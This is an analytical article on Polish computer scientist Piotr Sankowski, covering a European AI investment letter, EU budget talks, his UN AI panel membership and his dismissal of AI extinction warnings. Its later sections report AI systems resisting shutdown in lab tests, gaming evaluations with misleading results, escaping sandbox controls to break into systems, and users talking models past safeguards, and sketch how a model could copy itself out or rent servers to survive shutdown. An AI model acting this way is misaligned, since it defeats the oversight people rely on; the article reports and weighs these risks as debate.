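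The remaining priority is a standing strategy with published targets for investment, computing power, talent and adoption, which heads of government would review every year. Kostanic reported that The54 also plan an AI Index to hold leaders to account. An index could be useful even if governments refuse to set targets, because it would let outsiders compare countries. It would be more convincing if people with no stake in the spending compiled it.

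### Should Europe race at all?

The gap the signatories describe could also support the opposite conclusion. Europe has about 5% of the world's computing capacity and America has 72%, so Europe might do better to rent the most expensive models, which others would pay to develop, and spend its own money on using them in factories, hospitals and laboratories. Most of the economic benefit of a general technology goes to those who use it well. Sankowski is closer to this view than the letter's language about a heavyweight fight suggests. In the 2025 talk he told Poland to "find specializations" and proposed personalised education, robots and other physical systems, AI for science, and AI for defence.

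The two sides disagree about whether Europe can count on access to American models. If American companies will always sell Europeans their best models at a reasonable price, specialising in applications is clearly the better use of limited money. If a foreign government or supplier might cut Europe off, or raise the price once nobody has an alternative, Europe needs a fallback. But the fallback only has to be good enough to keep hospitals and armies running, which is a much cheaper goal than to "compete and win", as the letter's last chapter is titled. The signatories would have a stronger case if they separated the two goals.

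Sovereignty can also turn into self-sufficiency at any price, because a preference for European suppliers has no natural limit, even though nobody in the letter proposes to cut Europe off from foreign technology. Public services would then pay more for worse tools, protected companies would have less reason to improve, and the United States might retaliate. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, has already raised the last worry in the budget talks, warning of an American backlash against a proposed digital services tax, as Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) reported in *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding*.

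Many of the signatories could also gain from what they ask for. ElevenLabs, DeepL and OVHcloud are the kind of European provider that would win contracts if EU IT budgets favoured European firms. Sankowski directs a public AI institute that hosts an ELLIS unit, and in 2025 he still listed MIM Solutions, the AI company he had helped set up, among his affiliations. These interests are a reason to want a stated sum, conditions on quality and independent measurement, all of which the signatories could accept with little difficulty. They don't make the arguments wrong, and it would be hard to find people who understand the industry and have no stake in it.

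### Tusk's support and the November summit

In October 2024 researchers wrote to Donald Tusk to ask why Sankowski had lost his job. Tusk later became the most prominent supporter of the 2026 letter. On 14 November, before the press had that letter, Warsaw Business Journal's *Tusk issues statement proposing unification of Europe on AI race* (2026) reported that Tusk wanted European countries to pool their AI funding, create leading research institutes and make the 28th regime work.

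On 19 November Tusk answered the letter directly by announcing a high-level AI summit in Warsaw for early 2027. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Tusk chce zorganizować europejski szczyt AI w Polsce. Wskazał kluczowe cele* (2026), the agenda has two main projects. An "EMBL for AI", named after the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which is jointly funded by many countries, would bring scientists and computing power together to develop European models. An "Airbus for AI" would be a consortium for AI in industry and the physical world. Tusk also wanted Europe to give up a purely defensive approach to regulation. This is political backing, and the laboratory is close to what the signatories asked for, but he attached no money to it.

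Sankowski had said that the real test would come at the budget summit a week later. António Costa, the president of the European Council, went into the summit with a compromise of about €1.78 trillion, some 10% less than the Commission had proposed in July 2025. Costa's plan would cut the Commission's proposal for "competitiveness, prosperity and security" by about 16%, according to Zhu and colleagues. But it would still raise competitiveness spending by 120% and the research programme by 57% compared with the 2021–2027 budget, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026).

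The leaders agreed on nothing. They stopped in the early hours of 27 November, after more than 12 hours of talks, and cancelled the second day. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the cuts a "strategic mistake", while the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, thought the budget was still too large and tied his support to all 27 countries helping to finance Ukraine. Europe has therefore neither passed nor failed Sankowski's test, because the leaders set no allocation for AI or anything else. They mainly disagreed about the size of the budget, money for farms and regions, and Ukraine.

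Those quarrels show how hard it will be to win an AI allocation. Merz wants a smaller total budget with more emphasis on competitiveness, which would mean taking money from farms and regions. Poland belongs to the Friends of Cohesion, a group of 17 countries that wants to protect that spending. Tusk can easily support The54 as long as he doesn't have to say what Poland would give up for it.

The leaders meet again on 17 and 18 December. Macron has said that if they do not agree by the end of the year, he will not reopen the talks so close to France's presidential election in April and May, and his successor would take over in the second half of 2027. That would leave the EU a few months at most to pass the necessary laws before the new budget is due to start in January 2028.

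## The UN panel and his views on AI risk, 2026

Sankowski is one of the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence about the technology for all UN member states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the members on 4 February 2026. He said the UN had selected them from more than 2,600 candidates. Sankowski is the only Pole on the panel, according to Science in Poland's *Poland's Professor Piotr Sankowski joins UN global panel on AI*. He called the appointment "a tremendous honor, but above all, a significant commitment".

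The UN General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Its mandate is to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and inform policy without prescribing it. For example, members could report that a safeguard does not work, but not tell governments which law to pass. Members serve in a personal capacity, so Sankowski does not represent Poland or the IDEAS Research Institute on the panel. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

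### What the panel reported in July

The panel released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July and presented it to governments in Geneva the following week. A first comprehensive report will follow in 2027. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, expects it to inform a second meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

Much of the panel's writing on risk concerns harm that AI already does. It mentioned AI-generated child sexual abuse material, criminals who use AI in cyberattacks, and chatbots that reinforce users' false beliefs, which it linked to several deaths. It also warned that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Novices might use AI to do damage in fields such as biotechnology and cybersecurity, and nobody has a reliable way to keep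 control of highly autonomous systems.

In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also found that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. This is a serious problem because developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

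The executive summary does not mention extinction, but the co-chairs used stronger language in a press release from the United Nations (2026). Bengio said science offers no guarantee against catastrophic harm from more capable AI, whether or not a malicious user is behind it, and Ressa spoke of risks "to our species".

We can't tell from this what Sankowski himself thinks. The members affirmed broad agreement with the findings, so he is unlikely to reject most of them, but the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point.

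One of the panel's findings does support his case for European capacity. Most countries, even many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, the panel wrote, so their governments have to take the developer's word that a model is safe. This is a good reason for Europe to train people who can inspect such models, though inspecting them costs far less than building them.

### The interview in *Polityka*

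On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the American AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI researching how to train models. In a social media post, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI more capable than the most intelligent humans. Fortune (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

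Two weeks later Katarzyna Czarnecka, who runs the science section of the weekly *Polityka*, asked Sankowski whether he too thought we were all going to die. "Of old age, certainly," he said. She explained that she meant because of AI, and he said no.

He gave his reasons in the same interview, which Czarnecka (2026) published as *Czy AI nas zabije?* ("Will AI kill us?"). He found it very sad that the media were spreading the prophecies of incompetent people who had not worked on the subject for long. He also said the claim was untrue because humans control AI and decide how to use it, although they could use it for bad purposes.

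Czarnecka pointed out that Coxon did not think current models were clever enough to wipe out humanity. He was warning about what might happen later if no international institution could control the pace of development. Sankowski replied that the warning was ill-considered and inconsistent. As an example, he said Coxon had announced that AI would start copying itself between computers like a virus. Sankowski called this impossible because language models are too large.

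The two sides are closer than they appear in this exchange. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Someone who put the chance at 15% could also answer "no" when asked whether we are all going to die, and still consider the risk an emergency. We can't tell from a plain "no" whether Sankowski thinks the risk is one in ten or one in a million, and governments should act very differently in those two cases.

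### Are the forecasters incompetent?

Discrediting Coxon does little to discredit the claim, because people with much longer careers have issued similar warnings, though Sankowski has a point that three years is a short career. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Bengio, who co-chairs Sankowski's own panel, has also issued warnings. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

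It would be more convincing to say that nobody is competent to forecast this. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers typically gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about losing control of AI, the typical answer was 10%. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The researchers were probably guessing, and their guesses depended on the wording. But if the experts can't tell whether the risk is 5% or 10%, it is hard to see how Sankowski could be confident that it is close to zero.

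Other sceptics question the motives behind the warnings. The science writer Philip Ball reaches the same conclusion as Sankowski and makes nearly the same joke. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Some experts in Interia Biznes' *Zagłada ludzkości czy marketingowy chwyt?* ("The end of humanity or a marketing ploy?") consider the warnings marketing. The companies do have a motive, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

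This explains Coxon's behaviour poorly. He gave up his job, urged colleagues to do the same and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on more capable models, which would hurt sales. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called for tools to slow automated AI development. Some of them may be wrong about the danger, but they are unlikely to all be advertising.

### Who controls AI?

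Humans mostly control today's models, and Coxon wouldn't deny it. i24NEWS reported that he told CNN the risk from current models was low. His main worry is an "intelligence explosion", which he thinks could begin as early as next year. An AI system would do the research needed to build a better one, which would do the same in turn, without human involvement. Hubinger fears that people could no longer follow or control this process. He says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't obviously on course to find one.

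Sankowski's argument does not address this. People control AI now partly because they can check what it does and understand most of the result, so their current control offers little reassurance if they lose that ability.

People's control over AI is already imperfect. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that models in an internal cybersecurity test had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models then broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Megyn Kelly Show's *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path...* (2026). Marks stressed that no one had asked the models to do this.

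Sankowski could fairly reply that OpenAI was running these models with reduced safeguards, and that people found out and responded. OpenAI tightened its security, and both companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, took steps to pause training while they investigated. The incident is therefore weak evidence that AI will kill anyone. But it contradicts the idea that what AI does depends only on how we decide to use it, because the models did damage that nobody chose.

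An expert makes an argument close to Sankowski's in Interia Biznes' *AI sama w sobie nie jest groźna* ("AI is not dangerous in itself"), saying that everything depends on people's intentions and commands. The article also blames problems on badly given commands, which concedes part of the alignment researchers' case. One of their main worries is that a system will carry out a command in a way its user never wanted, which can happen without anyone having bad intentions.

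Who "we" are also matters. In a CNN excerpt that Grabien published as *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, Coxon said that AI developers feel "compelled to race towards building a deadly technology" because they don't trust their rivals to build it safely. He said they would love an international body to let them go at a reasonable pace. No company controls the race, even if each controls its own models. In proposing this remedy, Coxon assumes that people can still decide how AI develops. Sankowski agrees, but they disagree about whether people are deciding it now.

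Czarnecka told Sankowski that, a few days after Coxon's posts, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had backed a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down and strengthen safeguards. The call is awkward for The54's initiative, which would add European competitors to the race, even though the initiative's signatories insist on protecting safety. An agreement to slow down gets harder to reach with every new company that has to sign it, even if Europe has so little of the world's computing capacity that it would not lead the race for a long time.

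### Are language models too large to copy themselves?

This is Sankowski's most technical argument and the easiest to check. If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) and each takes up one byte, the model is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries a billion bits a second can send it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

Running the copy is harder than sending it. The model must fit in fast memory to run at a useful speed, and a good gaming graphics card can hold only about 3% of it. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has just enough memory and costs several hundred thousand dollars. Sankowski is therefore right that a model of this size can't spread through home and office computers as a virus does.

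It doesn't have to spread that way, though. Data centres contain many suitable servers, and a model with money or stolen passwords could rent some. A handful of copies might be enough to keep it running after its developer switched off the original. Smaller models are also much easier to move. One with 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up 15 gigabytes, so the same connection can send it in two minutes. It also fits on a gaming graphics card, although it would be much less capable.

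Researchers have already had models copy themselves in controlled tests, usually after giving them the tools and access they needed. This falls far short of a model escaping a well-guarded data centre and surviving on its own, but it shows that "impossible" is too strong.

A model's size can still be a useful defence. If a developer limited the traffic leaving the machines that hold a model to a million bits a second, a terabyte would take about three months to get out, and someone would have a good chance of noticing. This only works if the developer sets the limit and the model can't get around it. It doesn't protect models that anyone can download.

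Coxon's warning does not depend on self-copying either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions self-copying as one of several things a rogue system could do in theory, along with evading human oversight. An AI agent can break into other people's computers over the internet while the model behind it stays where it is.

### Misuse

Sankowski accepts that people could use AI to do harm. In a quotation under the interview's main illustration, presumably his, he says that people can already use AI models fairly effectively to attack computer systems, and that some models have blocks but users can talk their way past them. The UN panel also reported that criminals have used AI to help with cyberattacks.

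This is hard to reconcile with the reassurance that humans control AI. The developer uses the blocks to try to control what a model does for users. If users can persuade the model to ignore the blocks, the people who decide how to use AI include anyone with an account who wants to misuse it.

According to Axios, experts generally fear that AI could lead to catastrophe in two ways: people could use it as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. Human control addresses only the second. A group that used AI to design a biological weapon might have full control of its software throughout. Sankowski could reply that killing everyone is much harder than killing millions, since a disease would have to reach every remote island and research station. That would have been a better argument for his "no" than the size of language models.
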